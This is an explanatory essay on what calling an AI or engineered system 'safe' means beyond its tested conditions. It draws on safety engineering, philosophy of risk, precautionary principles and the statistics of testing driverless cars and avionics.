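# What safety means for AI systems beyond the conditions they were tested in

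## Safety, hazards and the conditions a system was tested for

Safety engineering is the design of machines, and the organisations that run them, so that they do not injure people or destroy what people value. Most of it developed after the Second World War, in work on nuclear power, airliners, chemical plants and missiles. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), the engineer Nancy Leveson traces one branch, system safety, to the American missile programmes of the 1950s. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service. The Air Force could not blame pilots, as it had for earlier accidents, because the missiles had none.

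Engineers rarely call a bridge or an airliner safe without stating the conditions. A bridge is safe up to a certain load, and an airliner is safe within limits of speed, altitude and weather. This practice is harder to follow for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because people use them in surroundings that change, react to what the system does, and vary too much to test fully. Sooner or later such a system meets conditions nobody tested, and it is not obvious how far the earlier finding that it was safe still applies. Answering that question requires some terms, which a driverless taxi operating in one city can illustrate.

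### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm from the taxi could be a cyclist's broken leg, a flattened fence or a street blocked to ambulances. The textbook chapter *Safety*, on software that contains machine learning, lists death, injury, property damage, and damage to the environment or society as harms, along with milder ones such as stress and lost money. An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm.

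A hazard comes earlier. It is a state of a system that can lead to harm in some circumstances: the taxi doing 50 km/h, say, towards a pedestrian at the kerb whom its software has not detected. If the pedestrian waits, nobody gets hurt. The taxi's makers have no say over the pedestrian, but they have a good deal of say over how often their car is in that state, which is why safety engineers work on hazards and do not wait for accidents. (The usual definitions have critics. Peter Ladkin has argued that those of hazard and risk fail on a simple example.)

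Risk is possible harm, weighed by how likely and how severe it is. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act and *Framing Risk* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, both combine probability and severity in this way. Teams seldom actually multiply the two. According to *Safety*, rough grades such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough to decide which hazard to deal with first. Teams aim for a risk low enough to accept and don't expect to eliminate it.

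### Meeting the specification and serving the purpose

A specification states in writing what a system must do. The taxi's specification might require it to stop before reaching any person standing in its lane when it is travelling at up to 50 km/h on dry asphalt. Verification checks whether the taxi meets its specification, and engineers can do much of this with a dummy on a test track. Validation checks whether the taxi serves its purpose, which is to carry people around a city without hurting anyone. A taxi that stops for every standing dummy could still run over a man asleep in the road, and it would pass verification because its specification doesn't mention people lying down.

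In *Closing the gaps*, a study of how to assure and regulate automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) use "semantic gap" to mean the difference between the intended function and the specified one. They attribute this gap to the unpredictability of the surroundings and of the system itself, and to the transfer of decisions from a person to a machine that lacks the person's grasp of context. The importance of that transfer is easy to underestimate because human drivers don't need to be told, for example, that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it.

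### Why reliability is something else

Reliability is the probability that a thing does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines safety as the absence of accidents. Systems often have one without the other. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, the brakes work as designed, but they were not designed to stop the car in so short a distance.

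Leveson's 2003 paper describes a fuller case, from a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the program should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox when the computer had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate, as required. Every component worked as specified, but the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

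A safe system can also contain an unreliable part. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does, it may burst at a higher pressure and more violently. *Safety* explains that thinner walls and a relief valve can be the safer design. On the taxi, an independent radar might serve the same purpose as the valve by triggering the brakes for pedestrians whom the camera software misses.

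Reliability still matters. Airliner makers set a reliability target for each component, and this method has worked well. Leveson attributes its success partly to the slow pace of change in airliner design, which keeps past experience applicable. When computerised controls and cockpit displays were introduced, accident rates on the new aircraft rose and pilots began making different kinds of error. A reliability figure is therefore good evidence as long as the conditions it was based on still apply.

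The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles, distinguishes "functional safety" from "operational safety". Functional safety is protection against hazards caused by malfunctions, and operational safety is protection against hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a missed detection, fog, low sun or a passenger's foreseeable misuse. If a taxi's software misses a pedestrian in glare while every chip and sensor works, the failure is one of operational safety.

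### The design domain, the tested range and the street

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker says it is meant to work. For a car, these include place, time of day, weather, and the kind of road and traffic. The taxi's domain might be the streets inside the ring road at any hour, in dry or wet weather but not snow, at up to 50 km/h. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for describing such domains, treats the domain as unlimited for a "level 5" vehicle, the highest level on the industry's automation scale.

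A system's design domain is the set of conditions it is declared to be designed for. Its tested range is the set of conditions in which somebody has checked its behaviour, and is nearly always far smaller. If a street scene is described by ten features with five possible values each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, close to ten million. The taxi firm may have tested darkness, rain, roadworks and a funeral procession, but is unlikely to have tested all four together. A taxi that meets this combination is inside its design domain but outside its tested range. The firm may also test a few conditions beyond the domain, for instance to check that the car does not set off in snow. Burton and McDermid discuss ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a fault, in these terms. Engineers following the standard search for conditions that expose a system's weaknesses, then argue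 that few remain undiscovered. Burton and McDermid write that some inevitably remain for complex systems, and that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for how many are acceptable.

The conditions a car meets may fall outside either boundary. FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives a separate name to the conditions in the place where a firm will deploy the vehicle, and notes that some may lie outside the design domain. For example, it may snow there even if the maker has excluded snow from the design domain. The car's software can also have trouble determining whether the car is inside its domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which added rules for cars that park themselves, covers the case where a brief error in a car's position estimate makes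 it seem to have left its domain, and allows the car to carry on once the error clears.

A little arithmetic shows what tests contribute to an estimate of risk. Let P(c) be the share of driving done in condition c, and r(c) the rate of serious collisions in that condition. The overall rate is then

R = Σ P(c) · r(c), summed over all conditions c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's tests of a self-driving car find 1 collision per 10 million km on dry roads and 5 in rain, and that 90% of the test driving was dry. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The firm then expands to a city where 40% of driving is in rain, and the rate rises to 2.6, although the car drives no worse in rain than before. A difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix met in use is called a distribution shift. The firm can manage this shift because it has both rates and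 can recalculate the overall rate.

If the mix is instead 60% dry, 35% rain and 5% snow, the rate is 2.35 + 0.05 × r(snow). If the car's rate in snow is the same as in rain, the total is 2.6 again. If it is twenty times higher, the total is 7.35. The dry and wet tests don't show which is right, so anyone who picks a value for r(snow) is relying on physics, experience with similar cars, or a hopeful guess.

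Regulators mostly handle this by limiting what they ask makers to show. In the European Commission's 2022 regulation, "unreasonable risk" means more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable situations "within the operational design domain". In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must show there is no unreasonable risk, that their systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that makers must keep monitoring performance after deployment. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft's approach as built on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Part of the package, a draft Regulation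 under a 1958 treaty, is still pending. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gives the treaty's parties six months to object, and stopping the Regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them.

### Four ways of leaving the tested range

The taxi can encounter a new input, such as a sinkhole or a sculpture made of traffic lights on a street it has driven a thousand times. The city, the car and the job have not changed, and only this scene is unlike anything in the tests.

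A car's environment can change even if the car doesn't. The city might open a tram line, or cyclists might learn that the taxis always give way and start cutting in front of them. A figure that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular place. Leveson points out that a bird strike is much more likely to bring down an aircraft at Midway Island than at most other airfields. Burton and McDermid add that society's view of what risk is tolerable also changes, so a safety argument can go out of date even if nothing on the road does.

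The system can also change. The firm might install an update or a different camera, or give a chatbot a new tool, such as the power to send e-mail or run code. The old tests were then done on a somewhat different system from the one in use. Nuclear engineers ran into a version of this problem when computers arrived. Their very low calculated accident probabilities depended on several barriers failing independently, which was plausible while the barriers worked on different physical principles. Leveson notes that replacing physical devices with software undid that assumption, and that this slowed the adoption of computers in the industry.

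Finally, people can put an unchanged system to a new use. One of the Atlas silos had a lift whose counterweights were suited only to raising a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it. The designers had not considered that, when there was no war, the crew would have to lower the missile with its fuel still aboard. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, when the missile dropped and exploded. The explosion left a hole about 100 feet across where the silo had been 40 feet across. Using the taxi firm's cars to deliver parcels at night would be a similar change of use, with lower stakes.

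Real cases tend to mix these. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* was away from her normal route when she capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The loading ramp there did not suit ships of her type, so crews filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow to it. She sailed with her bow doors open, and water flooded the undivided car deck. *Engineering a Safer World* records that, a few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed safely from Dover to Zeebrugge with her bow doors open. That crossing did not show that the practice was safe, because the outcome also depended on factors such as speed and water depth.

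Keeping the four apart is useful because different people can notice them. A firm knows when it ships an update. A customer knows about a new use that the maker may never hear about. A change in the environment often has no specific date, and a new input may be in view for only two seconds.

### Behaviour fitted to examples

In a hand-written program, an engineer states the rule, such as "brake if the distance to the obstacle is less than the stopping distance." A colleague can read the rule, compare it with the specification, and work out what the program will do at a distance that was never tested. To build a learned system, engineers choose a function f with many adjustable numbers w, collect examples (images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ), and run an algorithm that adjusts w until the average error on the examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ), is small, where L measures how wrong each answer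 is. Because this average covers only the collected examples, two settings of w can give the same answers on all of them but different answers on an image that isn't among them, such as one of a pedestrian in snow.

There is also no full specification to check the result against. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, which is why engineers use examples instead. *Safety* advises engineers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and to build safeguards around it. Hand-written software can have a semantic gap too. The reactor's program met its specification, but the specification was wrong about the plant. With a learned model, though, engineers lose most of their ability to find out, by reading the component itself, what it will do in untested conditions.

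Leveson quotes a story about a DC-10 airliner that crashed near Paris because of a faulty baggage door. An interviewer asked the head of the American aviation regulator how he could still consider the door safe, and he replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it." The answer sounds absurd, but it is consistent if "safe" means only that the door passed its tests under the conditions of those tests. Passengers presumably want the word to mean more, which raises the question of what, if anything, "safe" means once a system is operating outside the conditions it was tested in.

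## Whether "safe" means anything outside stated conditions

Two different arguments conclude that "safe" means nothing outside stated conditions. Both claim too much, but each contains some truth about how people misuse the word. David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argues that nobody has said what would make a general AI model unsafe, so calling one safe is empty. The other argument is that international standards define safety using probabilities, which we don't have for untested conditions.

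### Manheim's metal rod

Manheim's essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, from 2023, starts from the practice of verification. A metal rod has a rating: it will carry a certain weight for a certain time within a certain range of temperatures. Engineers can check all of this, and the rod may pass for one range of temperatures and fail for another. Manheim thinks nothing comparable exists for a language model. Step by step, the argument runs:

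1. To call a thing safe is to say that it meets some requirement, written or implicit, which it could have failed to meet.
2. Nobody has set out what a general AI model must and must not do, or where people may and may not use it.
3. Testers who attack such a model to find its faults (a practice known as red-teaming) look for many known kinds of failure, but have no standard fixed beforehand.
4. So nothing would count as the model's failing, and calling it safe says nothing.

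The essay also calls a model unsafe unless its maker states its safe uses, checks it against a relevant standard and rules out other uses before releasing it. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's conclusion, because if nobody has fixed what would make a model unsafe, "unsafe" should be as meaningless as "safe". The claim makes more sense as a rule about the burden of proof, under which everyone treats the model as unsafe until its maker shows otherwise.

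Readers objected in the comments. One imagined a rod that meets the standard for some part of a car, and then the same rod in a world where nobody ever wrote the standard. The car is equally safe in both worlds. The reader agreed that fitting the rod without a standard would be foolish, but that is a criticism of whoever fits it and doesn't make the rod any weaker. The reader added that passing a standard helps only if the standard is reasonable. People need an idea of safety that doesn't come from the standard to judge that, so "safe" can't simply mean "meets the standard".

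Another reader noted that no committee has written a standard for grizzly bears, but people know roughly how bears act and how to behave near them, and can sensibly say in which situations a bear is safe. Manheim replied that anyone who knows a thing will reliably cause serious harm already has a clear idea of how it would be unsafe, and a way to check. The reader answered that things can be safe or unsafe without our knowing it. Manheim accepted this and offered a narrower thesis: if nobody can reasonably say the specific ways a system might be unsafe, nobody can claim that it is safe in those ways.

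The narrower thesis is much easier to defend. It concerns what people may claim, and it lets them make claims about one danger at a time. A third commenter had mentioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose staff tried and failed to get OpenAI's GPT-4 to do dangerous things. The commenter argued that this failure is some evidence that the dangerous behaviour is hard to bring about. The exercise was meaningless under the original argument, but under the narrower thesis it is evidence about only the dangers the testers had in mind.

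For physical machines, not much of the list of harms has to be written out. Discussing Leveson's definition of safety as freedom from accidents or losses, Ladkin notes that somebody has to stipulate what counts as a loss, but that people largely agree on the usual candidates, such as deaths, injuries, lost money and damage. One of Manheim's critics used an extreme case to argue that nobody needs a specification to call a thing unsafe if it kills 99% of life on Earth in ten years.

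The agreement has limits even for a bridge. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) points out that people hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses, but usually not if someone dives off it, drops a stone on a passing ship or commits a crime in a dark corner underneath. People have to decide whether a "safe" bridge also protects against those things.

There is much less agreement about what safety means for a chatbot. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop of researchers that Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems, finds no single concise definition and sorts the participants' definitions into three groups. Some concern the states a system may enter, and require, for example, that a car never exceeds the speed limit, that a small drone never hits the ceiling or, more vaguely, that bad things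 do not happen. Others require a system to withstand interference from adversaries, which overlaps with security. The rest concern the people who deal with the system, who may regard it as unsafe even when it satisfies the other definitions, for instance because it can't communicate what it is going to do or what its limits are. The participants also agreed that the same act can be trivial in one setting and serious in another. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs assistance.

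So Manheim is right that calling a chatbot "safe" without naming the harms conveys very little, but untested conditions are a different problem. The taxi firm knew before it built the car that running over a pedestrian is a harm, in snow or on a dry road. It doesn't know how often the car would do it in snow. Under the narrower thesis, the firm can say that the taxi is, or isn't, safe against hitting pedestrians in snow, though it may not have grounds for either claim.

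A related complaint, from one commenter on the essay, is that only applications of a model can be unsafe, not the model itself, leaving aside some exotic worries. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard reports a similar view from its fellow Jeffrey Snover, who argues that talking about "AI safety" means treating the technology as a system when it is a component of one. The rod example supports this view, since a rod also passes or fails only for a particular use. Still, a finding about a component can apply to many uses. The same commenter thought the GPT-4 tests had shown that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerous.

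### The argument from probability

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the two bodies behind it, reviewed the guide and confirmed it in July 2025. The guide defines risk much as the EU and NIST do. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, on the current values of their society. From these definitions a sceptic can argue:

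1. A system is safe if it carries no intolerable risk.
2. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
3. Whether a risk is tolerable therefore depends partly on a probability.
4. In conditions that nobody has tested, nobody has that probability.
5. So in those conditions the system is neither safe nor unsafe.

The taxi firm has no value for r(snow), so it can't complete the sum for its new city and compare the total with the level people tolerate.

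The guide partly resolves this problem. According to ISO/IEC, the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, when it means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. The guide advises avoiding the word where possible and naming the objective instead, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one. If "safe" covers only recognised hazards, it can apply in a condition for which nobody has a complete set of figures.

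If "safe" means protected from recognised hazards, a product can stop being safe when someone recognises a new hazard, even though the product hasn't changed. Car airbags illustrate this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), an entry by Hansson, describes how engineers prepared for the mass introduction of airbags around 1990 by staging crashes with dummies of many body weights and shapes, including infants and pregnant women, and adjusting the design. Inflating airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers then reduced those injuries by studying real accidents. By this definition, the early airbags were safe against these injuries until someone recognised the hazard. Most people would say instead that the airbags had been less safe than everybody thought.

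The weaker point in the sceptic's argument is the step from "no tests" to "no probability". Without tests, engineers can still draw on what they know about how rubber grips ice and on records from other cars. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can always produce a number, though, like many estimates, it may be poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that, strictly, people know probabilities only in idealised cases such as fair dice and coins. Treating a probability as known in a real decision is a simplification, and it is more reasonable for a component with a long service record than for a new one. If "safe" lost its meaning wherever the probability was uncertain, it would lose its meaning on dry roads too, and for bridges and airliners. The difference between tested and untested conditions would then be one of degree, whereas the sceptic set out to show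 a difference in kind.

### Counting what nobody knows

A stronger reply is that safety is more than low risk. Suppose two firms each estimate that their cars will have 5 serious collisions per 10 million km in snow. One has driven in snow for ten winters. The other used its figure for rain and assumed that snow is no worse. The estimates are equal, but most people would rather ride with the first firm.

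Niklas Möller argues in *Analysing Safety* (2005) that a concept of safety has to reflect this difference. The traditional definition makes safety the inverse of risk, so the lower the risk, the higher the safety. Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, uses that definition in material on aviation safety, taking it from the Society for Risk Analysis's 2018 glossary. Möller objects that it leaves out gaps in knowledge. Every evaluation of risk is an estimate by people who may be missing something, so it carries some epistemic uncertainty.

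Möller developed the point with Hansson and Martin Peterson, and it recurs throughout Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006). The thesis argues that engineers' own methods make sense only if safety includes reducing uncertainty as well as risk. It therefore rejects the common criticism that the public is irrational for refusing a risk that experts consider small. Even where the experts do know more, it argues, someone who cares about safety also has reason to care about how much the experts don't know.

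Hansson illustrates this with safety factors. An engineer who builds a bridge to a safety factor of 2 designs it to bear twice the greatest load expected in practice. On standard accounts, the extra strength is meant to compensate for higher loads or worse materials than foreseen, a flawed theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probability distributions, although they rarely have enough data on the extremes, where the danger lies. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use. Hansson finds it hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

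In Hansson's best example, an imaginary shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. Analysts put the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and the same money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson says the engineer should still include lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong.

Some algebra shows how much that possibility can matter. Let p be the calculated chance that the ship sinks, q the chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and s the chance of sinking if it is. The overall chance is

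(1 − q) · p + q · s.

If p is one in a billion, q is one in a thousand and s is one in a hundred (all invented figures), the overall chance is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The cost per life saved falls by the same factor, from $1 billion to about $100,000, which makes the lifeboats look like very good value.

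A defender of the traditional definition could say this supports it, since the sum turns the uncertainty back into a probability. That works only if somebody can supply q and s. Hansson argues that often nobody can, and that a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway. The Swedish plan for nuclear waste follows the same reasoning. The waste is sealed in copper canisters, which are surrounded by clay and buried deep in rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, this series of barriers is unnecessary, but the canister might fail for a reason that nobody included in the calculation.

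Terje Aven, a risk researcher, has replied that all this depends on what "risk" means. Aven (2010) describes the field as chaotic: some definitions rest on probabilities, some on expected values and others on uncertainty, and some people treat risk as a feature of the world while others tie it to what the assessor knows. *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* lists as myths the claims that risk equals expected value and that probabilities can express it. If risk already includes uncertainty about the consequences, safety can again be defined as the opposite of risk, and the two-firm example shows only that the second firm's car is riskier than its estimate suggests.

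Möller denies that safety is only low risk, and Aven denies that risk is only probability and severity. The difference is largely one of vocabulary, and either position can be used to answer the sceptic. On both, a missing probability counts against the system, so the word "safe" still has meaning. A firm with no idea how its taxi behaves in snow can still meaningfully say that the taxi is less safe in snow, as far as anyone can tell, than on the dry roads where it has a long record.

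Making safety depend partly on knowledge puts some strain on the concept. Hansson's encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who doesn't know whether the grass snake is poisonous. That person is uncertain but runs no risk of being poisoned, because the species has no poison. The snake was always safe if safety is only about the world, but if safety also depends on knowledge, the snake becomes safer when the person reads a field guide, which sounds wrong. Möller accepts that a strictly objective concept of safety is out of reach and proposes an "intersubjective" one, which depends on shared knowledge and so is neither one person's opinion nor a plain fact about the snake. That reasonably describes what experts can deliver, but there is still a plain fact about whether the snake is poisonous, and that fact matters more to anyone about to pick it up.

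### Irreversible losses

A taxi firm can recover from some wrong guesses. If its cars park badly in sleet and dent a few bumpers, it pays for the damage and improves the software. Other losses are irreversible, and many people think uncertainty should weigh more heavily when those are possible. This idea is usually called the precautionary principle, though it has many versions.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, holds that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, is more demanding. It calls for precautionary measures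 when an activity threatens human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents, much as Manheim puts it on whoever releases a model. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes an even stronger version, under which society should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. That paper adds that people generally reserve precaution for cases where they can't assign probabilities or predict accurately. Many of the conditions an AI system hasn't been tested in fit that description.

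The maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is one way to make precaution exact. On its own, it is far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is more than 5. But if each option has a 99% chance of its better outcome, the expected values are 6.99 and 14.9. Choosing the first option then gives up more than half the expected value to avoid a 1% chance of getting 5 instead of 6.

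The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, borrowed from John Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities, the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. A taxi firm facing its first ice storm might well meet all four. It has no collision rate for ice, it can do without one evening's fares, a skid could kill somebody, and skids are a realistic risk on ice, so under Gardiner's rule it should park the cars.

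Even then, it isn't always obvious which option is the cautious one. In one of Hansson's examples, a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. Adding it would also do some harm to animals that drink from the lake. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
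|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the better choice is to do nothing, since the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best choice in the same column and selects the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Adding iron could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by as much as 7, so under this rule the better choice is to add the iron. Its supporters like the weight it gives to benefits that would be lost through excessive caution. Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst case, and sides with maximin.

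Critics' more serious objection is that precaution can forbid every option. Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam and faces a flood bigger than any in its tests. If the operators leave it running, it might open the gates too far and flood the town below, but if they switch it off, a tired crew might open them too late and the dam might fail. Both options could plausibly lead to catastrophe, so the strong version of the precautionary principle restricts both, even though the operators have to choose one.

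This objection defeats the strong version as a general rule, but weaker versions mostly escape it. The Rio wording removes an excuse for delay but forbids nothing. Gardiner's version does not apply to the dam, because neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. David Resnik asks only for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, where "reasonable" takes in cost, effectiveness and proportion to the threat. Per Sandin thinks people should do what a cautious person would do, and such a person would be unlikely to adopt a rule that contradicts itself. The encyclopedia points out, however, that Sandin's formula doesn't specify when people should follow the cautious person's example. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, describes a debate that began in "skepticism and scorn" and has developed quickly since. Under any of these versions, though, the dam's operators still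 have to compare two bad risks with very little evidence.

Taking precautions also doesn't settle whether the system is safe. Hansson's encyclopedia entry describes an airliner that may have a serious engine defect. It is better to delay the flight and find the engine in good shape than to fly with a defective one, but agreeing with this doesn't require believing that the engine is defective. Similarly, the taxi firm can keep its cars off the ice without claiming that they are dangerous there. Some writers want caution to shape beliefs as well. Hans Jonas proposed giving more weight to pessimistic forecasts than to optimistic ones, and critics answered that this would distort people's picture of the world over time. Peterson's version applies to decision makers and not to scientists, which seems better.

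### A lucky crossing

Much of the disagreement over "safe" comes from people using the word for three different claims. The first is the factual claim that a thing will not cause harm. Leveson uses the word this way, as did the reader who imagined the same rod with and without a standard. The second is that someone has good enough reasons to expect no unacceptable harm. Manheim's narrower thesis and Möller's intersubjective concept both concern this kind of claim. The third is that the thing complies with a standard, which is what the regulator who defended the DC-10's baggage door meant.

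The three differ when a system gets through an untested condition by luck. The taxi's declared domain covers wet weather but not snow, so it includes freezing rain, although nobody has tried the car on ice. One night in freezing rain, the taxi brakes for a red light, slides four metres past the line and stops on an empty pedestrian crossing. Its sensors log the slide, and the passenger gets home.

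The taxi was safe on that one trip, in that it hurt nobody, but most people want to say it was still dangerous because a man had been pushing a pram over the crossing ten seconds earlier. This fits Duncan Pritchard's account of risk, in which an event is risky if it happens in close possible worlds, meaning ways things could easily have gone with the relevant starting conditions unchanged. A world in which the man sets out ten seconds later is very close. The same reasoning applies to the lucky crossing by the sister ship of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has made clear how to measure the distance between possible worlds. Engineers manage with the rougher idea of a hazard, which includes a taxi sliding towards a crossing even when nobody is on the crossing.

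The lucky trip does even less to justify the claim that the taxi is safe on ice. The firm had no good reason to call it safe beforehand, and the passenger's arrival does not provide one, because even a car that hit somebody on one icy crossing in ten would make a single crossing without a collision nine times out of ten. If anyone at the firm reads the log of the slide, they will have a reason to call the taxi unsafe there. Participants in the 2025 workshop similarly thought people should regard models as unsafe if they make a correct prediction for the wrong reasons.

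Compliance is the least affected. If the taxi's approval covers wet weather in general, the taxi complied before, during and after the slide. If the approval covers only the conditions in the test report, it does not apply to ice. Either way, this would be true even if the man with the pram had been on the crossing.

The factual sense of "safe" still applies outside the tested range, as long as someone has named the harm. There is a truth about how the taxi behaves on ice, just as there was about the rod that had no standard. That truth is little help to a dispatcher who has to decide tonight and can't look it up. Compliance applies only within the conditions the standard covers. But a standard can require things that also help outside those conditions, as lifeboats do, and meeting it is then a reason for confidence.

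The justified claim is also still possible, but it has to rest on something other than tests in that condition, such as the physics of tyres on ice, a wide margin in the braking distance, or a second system that works when the first does not. These reasons belong in a safety case, and they may support only a modest claim. For freezing rain, the firm might be able to defend "the taxi will pull over before the roads freeze" long before it could defend "the taxi can drive on ice", but it would still have to show that the car can detect when the roads are about to freeze.

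## What test results can show about untested conditions

Suppose the taxi has made 10,000 trips without a serious collision, and its future trips will have the same mix of streets, weather and traffic. It could still have a serious collision, because a car that has one every 20,000 trips on average would have such a record more than half the time. We need to estimate statistically how high the chance of a collision could still be before we can say what the tests show about other conditions.

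### What a clean record shows

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which for the taxi is 3 in 10,000 trips. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test programme in 20 would finish without a failure. It is not the probability that this taxi's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

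Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. At the time, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they did no worse, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Self-driving cars will sometimes kill people, though, and measuring their fatality rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars are harder to assess because they fail less often. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think the public may insist on cars 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Showing that cars are 100 times safer would take 27.5 billion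 miles without a death.

Aviation regulators are stricter still and want failures that would bring down an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flying hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and showing that a system meets the target by the 3/n rule would take three times as long without a failure. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that, with ten copies on test, engineers should expect to wait about 114,000 years for the first failure.

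Programmers also fix the bugs they find, so they might predict a program's reliability from how much each repair improves it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. This estimate assumes that the trend continues through 17 bugs nobody has seen. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, but software that acts rarely and can be tested quickly would need much less testing time. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough.

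Airliners meet their targets anyway because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, their makers don't rely on tests alone. With no other information, n failure-free hours give only about an even chance of another n. But suppose engineers have studied a design closely enough to be 95% sure it contains no fault that could cause the failure. If there is a fault, the worst case is that it causes failures too rarely to show up in n hours of testing but often enough to show up in the next 10n. Even allowing for that worst case, the chance of a failure in those 10n hours is only about 4%.

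Most of that assurance comes from studying the design, which would have put the chance of a failure at no more than 5% even without any tests. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a study infeasible for learned systems because their inner workings are opaque. Learned systems therefore lack the evidence that lets aircraft makers manage with a practical amount of testing.

### The record of the robotaxis

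When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles, almost always with a trained driver ready to take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. Waymo's published figures count deaths and serious injuries together, and the company says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes alone.

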